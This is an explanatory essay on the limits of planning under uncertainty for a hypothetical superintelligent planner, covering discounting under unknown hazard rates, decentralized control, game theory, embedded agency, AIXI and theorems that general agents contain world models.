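More complicated networks are harder to test. If some tasks happen only under certain conditions, such as a repair after a failed inspection, the test becomes PSPACE-complete (*Dynamic Controllability of Conditional Simple Temporal Networks is PSPACE-complete*, 2016). *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (Bhargava and Williams, 2019) classifies how hard it is to test networks that combine conditions, either-or choices and uncertain durations.

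Guaranteeing deadlines also makes schedules longer. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) calculates the smallest buffer that guarantees every deadline in a factory when added to each job's shortest possible time. This buffer equals the largest total overrun that any job could have. Suppose a job has 100 tasks in a row, each taking two or three days with equal probability. The buffer is 100 days, so the promised time is 300 days. If the tasks vary independently, 262 days would be enough more than 99% of the time. The guarantee is worth the extra 38 days only if missing the deadline would be very expensive. Nobody can calculate such a buffer for tasks with no known maximum duration, such as proving a theorem.

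### Unknown deadlines as discounting

An agent may also not know how long an opportunity will last. If the opportunity has a known, constant 1% chance of ending each week, the agent can account for this with a weekly discount factor of 0.99. The opportunity then has about a 37% chance of lasting another 100 weeks.

Usually the agent doesn't know the hazard rate either. Suppose it thinks the opportunity is equally likely to be permanent or to have a 2% chance of ending each week. The average hazard is still 1%, but the chance of lasting 100 weeks is now half of 100% plus half of 13%, or 57%. Averaging over possible hazards always raises the chance of long survival, because most of that chance comes from the cases where the hazard is low.

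Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out the consequences for an exponential distribution of hazards, in which low rates are more likely than high ones. If the average hazard is k, the chance of lasting until time t is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is called hyperbolic discounting. It makes little difference over short periods and an enormous one over long periods.

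| Weeks | Chance of lasting if the hazard is known to be 1% a week | Chance of lasting if the hazard is unknown but averages 1% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% |

An agent that treats its average estimate of the hazard rate as a known rate will be far too pessimistic about long plans. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that every policy has the same value in a Markov decision process with an uncertain hazard rate as in one with the matching discount function. Their learning system estimates each action's value under many discount factors and combines the estimates to approximate hyperbolic discounting.

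People and animals often discount roughly hyperbolically. Fedus and colleagues describe a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million today, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. This can be rational if they are unsure of the hazard, the rate at which such offers fall through. If the hazard averages 20% a day, tomorrow's offer is worth about $917,000 today. But if the offer still stands after 365 days, the hazard is probably low, and the expected risk of waiting one more day is only about 0.3%.

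A consistent agent would still wait when day 365 came. An agent that reset its hazard estimate to 20% would take the $1 million, and someone could profit by repeatedly charging it to change its mind. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the correct update for a wider family of beliefs, gamma distributions. Under this update, the estimated hazard falls the longer the reward remains available.

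That reasoning fails if the true hazard is rising. A company that has kept a contract for five years while a competitor builds a better service shouldn't treat those five years as evidence that the contract is safe. Sozou's formula assumes a constant hazard whose value the agent doesn't know. For a new kind of project, the choice of whether to assume a constant hazard can matter more than any calculation that follows.

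### Waiting and keeping options open

An unknown deadline makes waiting risky, but not always risky enough to justify acting at once. Suppose a parcel company must choose between two depot sites. The right site would earn $10 million and the wrong one would lose $4 million. If the company chooses now, it has an even chance of being right, so it gains $3 million on average. If it waits for a survey, it will know which site is right, but the sites may no longer be for sale.

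With a 1% weekly hazard and a survey that takes 20 weeks, waiting is worth $8.2 million. With a 10% hazard it is worth $1.2 million, so the company should build now. The company should wait whenever the sites have more than a 30% chance of remaining available. If it knows that the hazard is 1%, it should wait for a survey that takes up to 120 weeks. If the hazard is unknown and follows Sozou's distribution with the same average, the limit rises to 233 weeks.

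The company could also pay both owners to hold the sites for 20 weeks. This would remove the risk and raise the value of waiting from $8.2 million to $10 million, so the hold is worth up to $1.8 million to the company. Money and other general-purpose resources similarly keep options open.

Unknown deadlines also favour plans that pay off in stages. Suppose one plan earns $100 million after 100 weeks and another earns $16 million every 20 weeks, for a total of $80 million. With a known hazard of 1%, the staged plan is worth $45.6 million and the single payment $36.6 million. With the unknown hazard, they are worth $51.7 million and $50 million respectively. Simon's second watchmaker gained from building in stable units for the same reason.

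### When to stop thinking

Planning takes time, and the opportunity to act may end before the agent has a plan. An anytime algorithm reduces this risk because it always has an answer ready and keeps improving it while it runs. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) uses anytime planning for robots that find one safe path and then look for shorter ones. The robot can use how much its path has improved over time to decide when to stop looking and start moving.

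The usual rule for the value of computation still applies, and the main downside of delay is the risk of losing the opportunity. Suppose a perfect plan is worth 100 points, and each hour of thinking halves the gap between the current plan's value and 100. The plan is worth 50 points after one hour, 75 after two and 87.5 after three. If the opportunity has a 1% chance of ending each hour, the agent should think for six hours, which gives an expected value of 92.7 points. If the chance is 10%, it should stop after three hours, with an expected value of 63.8 points.

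In the second case, a machine that thinks ten times as fast should stop after 36 minutes, which gives a value of 92.4 points. It does twice as much thinking in less time. Another tenfold increase in speed would raise the value only to 98.9. Speed therefore helps much more when opportunities disappear quickly than when there is plenty of time.

An agent that has several decisions to make must also divide its thinking time among them. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the best division can be hard even when the agent is only choosing which of several actions to investigate. An agent with anytime algorithms can still act if the division is imperfect, because each algorithm can return an answer whenever it is stopped.

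### From schedules to conditional policies

An uncertain duration can be an advantage when the deadline is unknown. Suppose a laboratory is developing a vaccine, and the project has a 1% chance of losing its funding each week. A method that always takes 100 weeks has a 37% chance of finishing in time. A method that takes either one week or 199, with equal probability, also averages 100 weeks, but it has a 56% chance because a quick success is almost certain to come before the funding ends. If the laboratory knew that its funding would last exactly 100 weeks, the first method would always succeed and the second would succeed only half the time.

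The variable method is more attractive if the laboratory can change course. Suppose it has two such methods, with independent durations, and needs only one to work. It can try one for a week, switch to the other for a week if the first hasn't worked, and return to the first if neither has. This raises its chance of success from 56% to 77%. A laboratory that knew both durations in advance would have a 78% chance, so in this case a simple conditional policy is almost as good as perfect foresight. With ten methods, the chance is about 98%.

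Such a policy can be short. The dispatcher's one-sentence rule for the hospital crew covers every journey time. *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (2024) describes software that works similarly, checking before a project begins that a workable strategy exists, then setting each start time as earlier tasks finish.

Unknown timing can still defeat a plan that has no useful way to change course. If a goal requires a single 100-week step, and there is a 10% chance each week that the opportunity ends, the plan will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. A better policy can't help unless it shortens the step or reduces the weekly risk. For most other long plans, unknown timing is a reason to replace the timetable with rules about what to wait for, how long to wait and what to do next. People already plan this way in factories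 and on building sites, so a superintelligence's advantage would depend on finding better rules, quicker routes or earlier signs of delay.

To measure that advantage, researchers could give increasingly capable systems the same simulated projects and compare their results with those of a planner that knew every duration in advance. Extra intelligence would add little if simple policies came close to that standard, as in the vaccine example, but a lot if they fell far short and the more capable systems did much better. The simulations would also need deadlines that depend on what the planner does, because a competitor who sees a company waiting for its survey may buy the site first.

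## Planning among other agents, with the planner inside the world

Unlike storms, people respond to a dispatcher's plans. Customers react to the company's announcements, and rivals try to anticipate its moves. Drivers also know things that nobody at head office has thought to ask about. The dispatcher's computer is part of the world it models, so a complete model would have to include the computer.

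### Knowledge spread among millions of people

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever has all the facts about a society's resources and preferences. He accepted that if one did, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. But an economy relies heavily on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty.

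Statistics can't include this knowledge, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in location and quality. If a report lists 40 idle vans in a region, the dispatcher can't tell that 30 of them are on the wrong side of a closed bridge.

Hayek also thought economic totals are stable because people adjust every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver, rather than because random changes cancel out. A planner that keeps only totals could therefore be misled by their stability, which may last only while someone else looks after the details.

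Market prices pass on the information people need. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and people everywhere use less tin, without needing to know why it became scarce. Hayek conceded that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same result. His argument is therefore about whether anyone could collect the information, and greater intelligence alone would not solve that problem.

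Hayek was responding to Oskar Lange, an economist who defended a form of socialism that kept prices. In Lange's scheme, a planning board raises the price of goods that run short and lowers the price of goods that pile up, so it must notice shortages but doesn't need to know their causes. In 1967 Lange added that a computer could solve the board's equations in less than a second, which looks optimistic compared with Shalizi's estimate for a detailed plan. In their reply to Hayek, Cockshott and Cottrell argue that firms already keep much of the relevant knowledge in records and computers instead of in people's heads.

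Sending the information would be easy today. If ten million people each sent the planner 1,000 characters of local news a day, it would receive under a million bits a second, about 1% of what a fast home internet connection can carry. Getting people to notice what matters and report it honestly is harder. A depot manager who wants more vans has a reason to exaggerate how many she needs.

A planner can sometimes remove an agent's reason to lie. Suppose a spare van is worth $500 to the north depot and $300 to the south depot, and each manager wants to maximise her own depot's profit. The planner asks for bids, gives the van to the higher bidder and charges the winner the other manager's bid. If both managers bid what the van is worth to them, the north depot pays $300 and gains $200. If the south manager instead bids $600 to win the van, she pays $500 for something worth $300 to her depot.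 Hayek noted that even a single mind with all the facts would need something like prices to avoid reworking the whole plan after every small change. A superintelligent planner might therefore run something much like a market inside its own plan.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could change Hayek's answer to the question of where decisions should be made. They start from the principle that an organisation should keep knowledge and decisions in the same place, which for Hayek meant leaving decisions to the person on the spot. Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, explains that in their model AI makes it possible to transfer tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily write down, and allows headquarters to process more of it. Decisions can then move to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms,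 more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find that early evidence largely fits these predictions. They also describe conditions that would still favour decentralisation.

Even a very good AI can't transfer knowledge that nobody has yet. Until a company offers evening deliveries, for instance, its drivers and customers may not know how many people would pay for them. To find out how much local knowledge still matters, a company could randomly assign some depots to a central AI and the rest to local managers. If the managers did better even when the AI had every record and sensor reading, they would probably be using knowledge missing from that data.

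### Copies that see different things

A superintelligence could also put a copy of itself in every depot. Decisions would stay local, and each would be made by a copy that shared the planner's goal. But the copies would see different things, so they would have trouble coordinating when they couldn't communicate.

Suppose two depots each hold a replacement for the same lost parcel, and the customer wants exactly one. A copy of the planner runs each depot and can see only its own road, which has a 50% chance of being blocked, independently of the other. If only the north depot ever sends a parcel, exactly one arrives half the time. If both send whenever they can, exactly one still arrives half the time, because both arrive a quarter of the time. No other pair of rules does better, so extra thought by either copy can't raise the success rate above 50%. If the north copy can tell the south copy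 whether its road is open, the south copy can send only when the north road is blocked, and the success rate rises to 75%.

Researchers call the general problem a decentralised partially observable MDP. Several agents share one reward, each sees only part of the state, and the planner must choose every agent's policy in advance. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that with two or more agents the problem is NEXP-complete when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in exponential time. No polynomial-time method can solve every case of this problem, whether or not P equals NP. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n), where n is the size of the problem. For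 n = 10, that is about 10^308, compared with about a thousand for 2^n.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle in which only certain tiles may sit next to each other. In an example with about a million squares on each side of the board, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. This takes 80 steps because the environment reveals the positions one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its own square, and they lose a point if the two tiles break a rule. Neither knows which square the other has seen, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same correct tiling of all trillion squares. The task has a short description, but finding such a tiling can be extremely hard.

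The problem is much easier if the agents can share what they see. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of warehouse robots whose central scheduler sees everything and controls every robot. This is an ordinary MDP, but ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. The scheduler can avoid listing them all because each robot interacts only with others in its aisle. If the network becomes unreliable and each robot has to rely on its own sensors, the robots face the decentralised problem.

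Even without communication, some cases are easier. Garrido-Merchán notes that the problem drops to NP-complete when each agent fully observes its own part of the world, no agent's actions affect what happens to the others, and only the shared reward connects them. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives polynomial-time methods for some problems with specific goals. It also finds that adding communication doesn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problems it studies. This is compatible with the warehouse example. Agents that share everything instantly and without penalty can act as one, but agents that must decide what to send and when have to plan their communication too.

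### Predictions that change what people do

People outside the organisation may respond to the planner's forecasts. Suppose 1,000 customers would visit a depot each day if it predicted no visitors, and one customer stays away for every two visitors it predicts. If the depot predicts 1,000, only 500 come, but if it predicts 667, about 667 come, so the forecast is right even though it changed what people did. The depot can find this forecast without knowing the rule by publishing the previous day's count each morning. Its forecasts then go from 1,000 to 500, 750, 625 and so on, and settle near 667. Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecaster can find an accurate forecast in a similar way, as long as voters respond smoothly to what the forecaster publishes.

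A published forecast can't be accurate if the people it describes are determined to prove it wrong. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine someone mapping the future route of a road whose builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. The map could be accurate if it were kept secret, but the mapmaker might reveal it by acting on it, for example by buying land along the route.

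### Opponents who toss coins

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The first player wins $1 if the coins match, and the second wins $1 if they differ. Suppose the second player tosses a fair coin and shows whatever comes up. If the first player shows heads with probability p, the chance of a match is

p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

The result is the same for every p. A superintelligence would win half the rounds, and so would a toddler.

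The minimax theorem generalises this. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) explains that in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy, often a random one, that guarantees her at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, even if her opponent knows the strategy in advance. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to choose each option at random with equal probability.

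A superintelligence could still gain a lot from people who don't randomise properly. If someone shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who notices can always show heads and win an average of 20 cents a round. In more complicated games, people may not know which strategy would protect them, and choosing moves at random can make them lose, as it usually would in chess.

A planner may also be able to get information that its opponent's randomness was supposed to hide. Roughgarden mentions a robot hand at the University of Tokyo that wins every game of rock-paper-scissors. It uses a high-speed camera to see the human hand taking shape, so it reacts to the person's choice rather than predicting it.

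The value of the game can also favour the side with more resources, even if its opponent acts at random to avoid being outguessed. If a smuggler picks one of ten depots at random, an agent with one inspector will catch him 10% of the time, wherever it places the inspector. With five inspectors at different depots, it will catch him half the time.

### Finding an equilibrium

If both players toss coins in matching pennies, neither can do better by changing strategy while the other keeps tossing. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game of pure competition, a computer can find one in polynomial time by linear programming. But most dealings are not purely competitive. Two parcel companies, for example, can both lose money in a price war.

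Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games in general. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) describes how researchers proved this first for four players, then for three, and finally for two. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, for the same underlying reason that every game has an equilibrium. Nobody knows a method that finds a solution quickly in every case. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), finding an equilibrium is about as close to NP-complete as it could be, given that one always exists.

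If the planner's opponents can't find an equilibrium either, they probably won't play one, and the planner does better to predict what they will do instead. In one well-known game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. In experiments that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, the average was about 37, so the best choice was about 24. A player who chose 0 would have lost to someone who roughly predicted the other players' choices.

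Garrido-Merchán points out that if the other players' behaviour is fixed and known, choosing the best response is an ordinary single-agent problem. It gets harder when everyone is learning at once, because old data come from strategies the others no longer use.

A large crowd can be easier to plan around than a few rivals. When many similar agents interact, a planner can replace them with their average behaviour, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of agents. Garrido-Merchán gives this factor as 0.316 for ten agents and 0.01 for ten thousand, and the error also depends on a constant specific to the problem. A parcel company can therefore plan around the average behaviour of a million customers, but it has to study its three main competitors individually.

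### A planner inside its own model

Demski and Garrabrant compare two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, because he isn't part of it. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, so she can't store a complete model of it. Demski and Garrabrant call her situation embedded agency.

The model doesn't fit because the computer and its surroundings have more possible states than the computer's memory alone. A computer with N bits of memory has 2^N possible memory states. Add a single light switch, and the computer and switch together have 2^(N+1) possible states. The memory can't hold a different record for each of them, however efficiently the computer uses it.

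This doesn't rule out a short description of the world. Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions, yet only be able to work out the consequences very roughly. A program can also contain its own source code. But if it tries to predict its next decision by fully simulating itself, the simulation has to run a simulation too, and so on without end.

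They worry more about how this affects the theory of learning. In the standard Bayesian account, an agent starts with a set of possible worlds and rules some out as evidence arrives. Many of the account's guarantees assume that the set includes the true world, but an embedded agent may have only rough models, all of them false. Its beliefs might then swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of averages could be badly wrong.

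An agent still has a useful guarantee about its predictions when none of its models is true. Forecasts can be scored in bits, so that giving 50% to what actually happens loses one bit and giving 25% loses two. An agent that starts with equal trust in 1,000 models will never lose more than about ten bits beyond the best model's total, even over a million forecasts. Coarse models can therefore support good predictions. Demski and Garrabrant note that the known guarantees about AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, still need the true world to be among its models.

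Too much self-knowledge can also cause trouble. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it better off, and takes the $10 if it finds none. If the agent is in fact going to take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that searches long enough will find a proof that relies on this rule, and will take the $5. Ordinary planning programs avoid this mistake because they treat every available action as possible and use the model to predict what would follow, without trying to prove what they will do.

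### Wolpert's limits on prediction

In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) proved that no "inference device" can be guaranteed to answer every question about the world that contains it. An inference device is anything that can receive a yes-or-no question and answer it, including a person with a computer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler version of the argument.

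A device that must answer yes or no cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer wasn't no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no. This holds even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even if the device has unlimited computing power. Adding a second device to handle such questions doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device with its own question that it can't answer correctly.

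He also proved that two devices can't each reliably predict the other if someone can set them up independently. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and ask Alice whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

These theorems rule out guaranteed accuracy on every possible question, which is a much higher standard than any planner needs. The questions a device can't reliably answer refer to its own answers, and the theorems don't prevent it from predicting when a million parcels will arrive. Wolpert also rejects the claim that a forecast can never allow for its own effects. Engineers routinely allow for such effects when they design control systems. The result about pairs of devices matters more in practice, because it means two superintelligent rivals couldn't both predict each other perfectly.

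### AIXI and its limits

AIXI, the ideal agent that marks the upper end of the range of possible planners, avoids all the difficulties of being embedded by standing outside its world. Marcus Hutter, who devised it, defined its choice of action at step k as

aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

where aₖ is the action, rₖ to rₘ are the rewards up to the last step m, q is a program that might be generating everything AIXI observes, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The last sum covers every program that fits what AIXI has seen so far and the possible future it is considering. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The alternating maxima and sums mean that AIXI considers every action it could take at each step and every observation and reward that could follow.

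No computer can carry out this calculation, partly because no general method can tell which programs will ever produce an output. Hutter also described a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. It takes about t × 2^l steps to choose each action. If l is 400, enough for a program of about 50 characters, a single decision takes more steps than Lloyd's estimate for the whole history of the observable universe. Genewein and colleagues mention more sophisticated approximations, but say that the problem of turning the theory into practical methods that work at scale is still unsolved.

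AIXI would also have trouble planning around another AIXI. It considers every world that a computer could simulate, but no computer can simulate AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore doesn't consider any world containing a second AIXI, so the usual guarantees don't apply. Genewein and colleagues report that the same work extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about others like themselves.

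Demski and Garrabrant describe an earlier solution called reflective oracles. These imaginary devices answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. When any definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random, much as a player tosses a coin in matching pennies. Agents that use these oracles can reason about one another without contradiction, but they still need unlimited computing power.

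### Coarse models of the planner and its rivals

A real planner can manage with a very rough model of itself. A dispatcher planning a year of deliveries assumes that she will review the plan every Monday, that each review will take about two hours, and that roughly one in ten of her estimates will be badly wrong. She doesn't try to predict what she will be thinking next March. A superintelligence could similarly use its own records to estimate its speed and error rate, then check whether those estimates held up.

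Rough models of other people also work, as long as people behave much as they did before. The models become less reliable when people can gain by surprising the planner, and least reliable when a rival is as capable as the planner and is modelling it in return. The planner and its rival would then each need to know what the other expected it to do. They could agree on rules that both can check, or they could randomise, but neither could count on any predictive advantage it might have over people.

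## How a goal determines which variables must be tracked

A planner's goal determines how rough its model can be. A dispatcher with a million parcels who cares only whether parcel 17 arrives needs to track only what affects that parcel, and can ignore most of the others. If the dispatcher cares about every parcel, there is far more to track. Some goals would require tracking more numbers than any computer could store.

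### From one parcel to every combination of parcels

The goal "parcel 17 arrives" depends on one yes-or-no variable. If parcels differ in value, maximising the total value delivered is an additive goal, which takes a million numbers to specify, one for each parcel. Other goals depend on combinations of parcels, since a left boot in one may be worth nothing without the right boot in another. Giving a value to every pair of parcels would take about 500 billion more numbers. In the most general case, every combination of delivered and undelivered parcels has its own value, and specifying the goal takes 2^1,000,000 numbers.

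No agent could store a list that long, so any goal an agent has must have a shorter description. But a goal with a short description can still be hard to achieve, just as a 3-SAT problem can be hard to solve even though its rules are short.

With an additive goal, the planner also doesn't need to know whether parcels tend to be late together, because the expected total depends only on each parcel's own chance of arriving on time. In the earlier example of a network with a 10% chance of a storm, 30,000 parcels are late on average, but the actual number is close to either 20,000 or 120,000. A second network might have no storms and a 3% chance of delay for each parcel independently, which also averages 30,000. For an additive goal, the two networks are equally good. But if a contract pays a bonus when no more than 25,000 parcels are late, the planner earns it about 90% of the time on the first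 network and almost never on the second, so a planner with that contract has to model the storm.

Even with an additive goal, the planner can't always decide about each parcel separately, because parcels share vans. Suppose 80 parcels are waiting for an extra van that costs $300 to send, and each is worth $5 more if it arrives today. No single parcel justifies the van, but delivering all 80 today adds $400 in value, so the planner has to consider them together to see that the van should go.

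A planner can often go back to deciding on each parcel separately by charging it for its space in the van. At $3.75 a parcel, 80 parcels cover the cost of the van, and each is worth more than its charge. With 1,000 vans, the planner needs only 1,000 prices to connect the decisions about a million parcels. But to set the right price, it has to know roughly how many parcels will travel, and a van must either go or stay, so prices may not produce the best plan.

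Goals about the past add variables too. If a vaccine must never get warmer than 8°C, the planner needs a yes-or-no variable for whether it has ever been too warm, in addition to its present temperature.

### Models that only have to be right about value

Suppose a million identical boxes are stored in 200 depots, and any box will do for any customer. There are about 10^2,301,030 ways to assign the boxes to depots, but the dispatcher needs to know only how many boxes each depot has. Those 200 numbers have about 10^821 possible combinations. Merging states this way loses nothing if each action yields the same reward in every state within a group and has the same chance of leading from each of those states to any given group. If the manufacturer recalls box 17, the dispatcher must also track that box's location, because it is no longer interchangeable with the rest.

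Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take this idea further. They start from the calculation in the Bellman equation. Two models are value equivalent if this calculation gives the same answer in both. In symbols,

T_π v = T̃_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in 𝒱

where T_π is the calculation under policy π in the true model, T̃_π is the same calculation in the simplified one, Π is the set of policies the agent considers, and 𝒱 is the set of ways it might value the next state.

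For example, a van has a 50% chance of reaching loading bay A, a 30% chance of reaching bay B, and a 20% chance of getting stuck in traffic. The dispatcher values either bay at 10 points and being stuck at 0, so sending the van is worth 8 points. A model in which the van reaches bay A 80% of the time and never goes to bay B also gives 8 points. Its error about the bays doesn't affect any decision. If the dispatcher later needs refrigeration, which only bay A has, bay B might be worth 4 points instead of 10. Sending the van is then worth 6.2 points, but the simplified model still gives 8.

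When a model has to handle more policies and value functions, fewer simplified models are adequate. Grimm and colleagues prove that with S states, A actions, m policies and k value functions, at most S(SA − mk) of the model's transition probabilities are free to vary, provided that none of the policies or functions is a combination of the others. With 100 states and two actions, a full model has 19,800 free probabilities. Two policies and ten value functions leave at most 18,000 free, while two policies and 100 value functions leave none, so only the true model is adequate.

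Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models fitted in the usual way, to predict every transition, on three small tasks that included catching a falling object and balancing a pole. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models were too small to represent everything. The researchers also conjecture that value equivalence explains the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go and chess without being given the rules. They acknowledge that this explanation leaves out many details of how MuZero works.

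*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that ordinary model learning doesn't consider what the model will be used for, so it may spend effort on irrelevant parts of the environment. But an agent that builds its model for a particular purpose has to know something about its future plans before it can tell what is irrelevant. For example, a model built for road deliveries may be useless for judging a plan to use drones.

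### Whether success requires a model

These results show that an agent can plan well with a partial model, but not how much of a model it must have. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published what they called the good regulator theorem. They claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system's results steady.

The theorem itself proves only that the simplest of the best regulators always makes the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby counted this rule for matching responses to states as a model. But a warehouse with thick enough walls stays cool in any weather if its heating system always does nothing. "Always do nothing" also gives the same response to the same state, but it contains no information about the weather.

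In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, calls the title and summary of the original good regulator paper possibly "the most misleading" he has ever seen in mathematics. Another critique, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, finds the main result correct but trivial. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. It instead proves the weaker claim that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator in terms of a model, which may exist only in the observer's description.

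Wentworth's correction adds the constraint that the regulator must compress the information it receives into a limited memory before it receives its task. If enough different tasks might come up, the best and smallest memory has to hold a model of the system.

Suppose an agent watches 1,000 tosses of a bent coin and will later have to bet on the next one. The order of the results doesn't matter, so it can keep just the number of heads, which takes ten bits instead of 1,000. If someone might offer it a bet at any odds, it can't discard anything more, because for any two different counts there are odds at which one count makes the bet worth taking and the other doesn't. But if it will only have to call heads or tails, it needs just one bit, recording whether heads came up more often. The wider range of bets forces the agent to keep a more detailed model.

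### The theorem that general agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a whole environment. The agent receives goals such as "reach this state next" or "reach this state eventually". Goals can be joined in sequence or offered as alternatives, and a goal's depth is the largest number of subgoals in any of its sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The failure rate δ is a form of regret, which measures how far an agent falls short of the best one.

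The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent sees the full state, and that its policy involves no randomness. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible events such as a crash that destroys the only van.

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between two ways of achieving a goal. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a van from Leeds reaches York on time. She gives the agent a goal that it can achieve by making 100 trips with either at most 60 on time or more than 60 on time. The agent's first action commits it to one of these options. She then repeats this with other thresholds. If 70% of trips are on time, a competent agent will switch from one option to the other at a threshold near 70. Its choices therefore reveal the probability, even if it has never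 written it down. The same method works for every transition in the environment.

If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When the true probability is 50%, this gives the following limits on the error, in percentage points.

| Goal depth | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
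| 11 | 24 | 32 | No useful limit |
| 101 | 7.5 | 10 | 22 |
| 1,001 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 10,001 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

An agent with a high failure rate must still have an accurate model if its goals have enough subgoals. This is true, for example, of an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals with 10,001 subgoals.

The limit is much looser for rare events. With a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the error for a one-in-a-thousand event can be nearly five times the event's probability, so the agent may assign the event a probability of zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with imperfect performance or limited depth need only sparse models that cover the more common transitions.

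The theorem gives no useful limit for agents that look only one step ahead, and a second theorem shows that none is possible. To choose the road more likely to get a van to York in the next hour, an agent needs to know only which road is better. It will make the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%, so we can't tell from its choices which figures are right. But with a goal that has several stages, the agent may have to compare the chance of three successes on one road with the chance of one success on another, and the answer depends on the actual figures.

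Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The average error in the recovered models was still low. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

They conclude that any general agent must learn a model of its environment, so its ability is limited by how well that environment can be learned. The theorem is about how much the agent must know. It leaves open how compactly the agent stores that knowledge and whether it uses the model to plan. An agent with a factored MDP, for example, can work out any transition when it needs to without storing them all.

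### Weaker assumptions and narrower goals

Later work removes several of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a version for agents that act partly at random, if they fail less than 50% of the time. It also shows that much simpler questions are enough. Suppose an agent would rather aim for three on-time trips in a row than for one late trip, but would rather aim for one late trip than for four on-time trips in a row. If it is choosing correctly, the chance of an on-time trip must be between 68% and 72%.

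Cifuentes's result for agents that can't see the full state applies even to an agent that can see nothing, because the test goals have no time limit and wandering at random eventually achieves whatever is possible. The agent only needs to know which alternative is more likely. If the goals refer to what the agent can observe instead of to hidden states, the agent may not need to know the true probabilities. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) handles limited observation differently, by testing the agent's predictions of what it will observe. An agent that does well on these tests must remember enough of the past to tell apart situations that lead to clearly different predictions. Nayebi's result also assumes only a low average failure rate, instead of a limit that holds for every goal.

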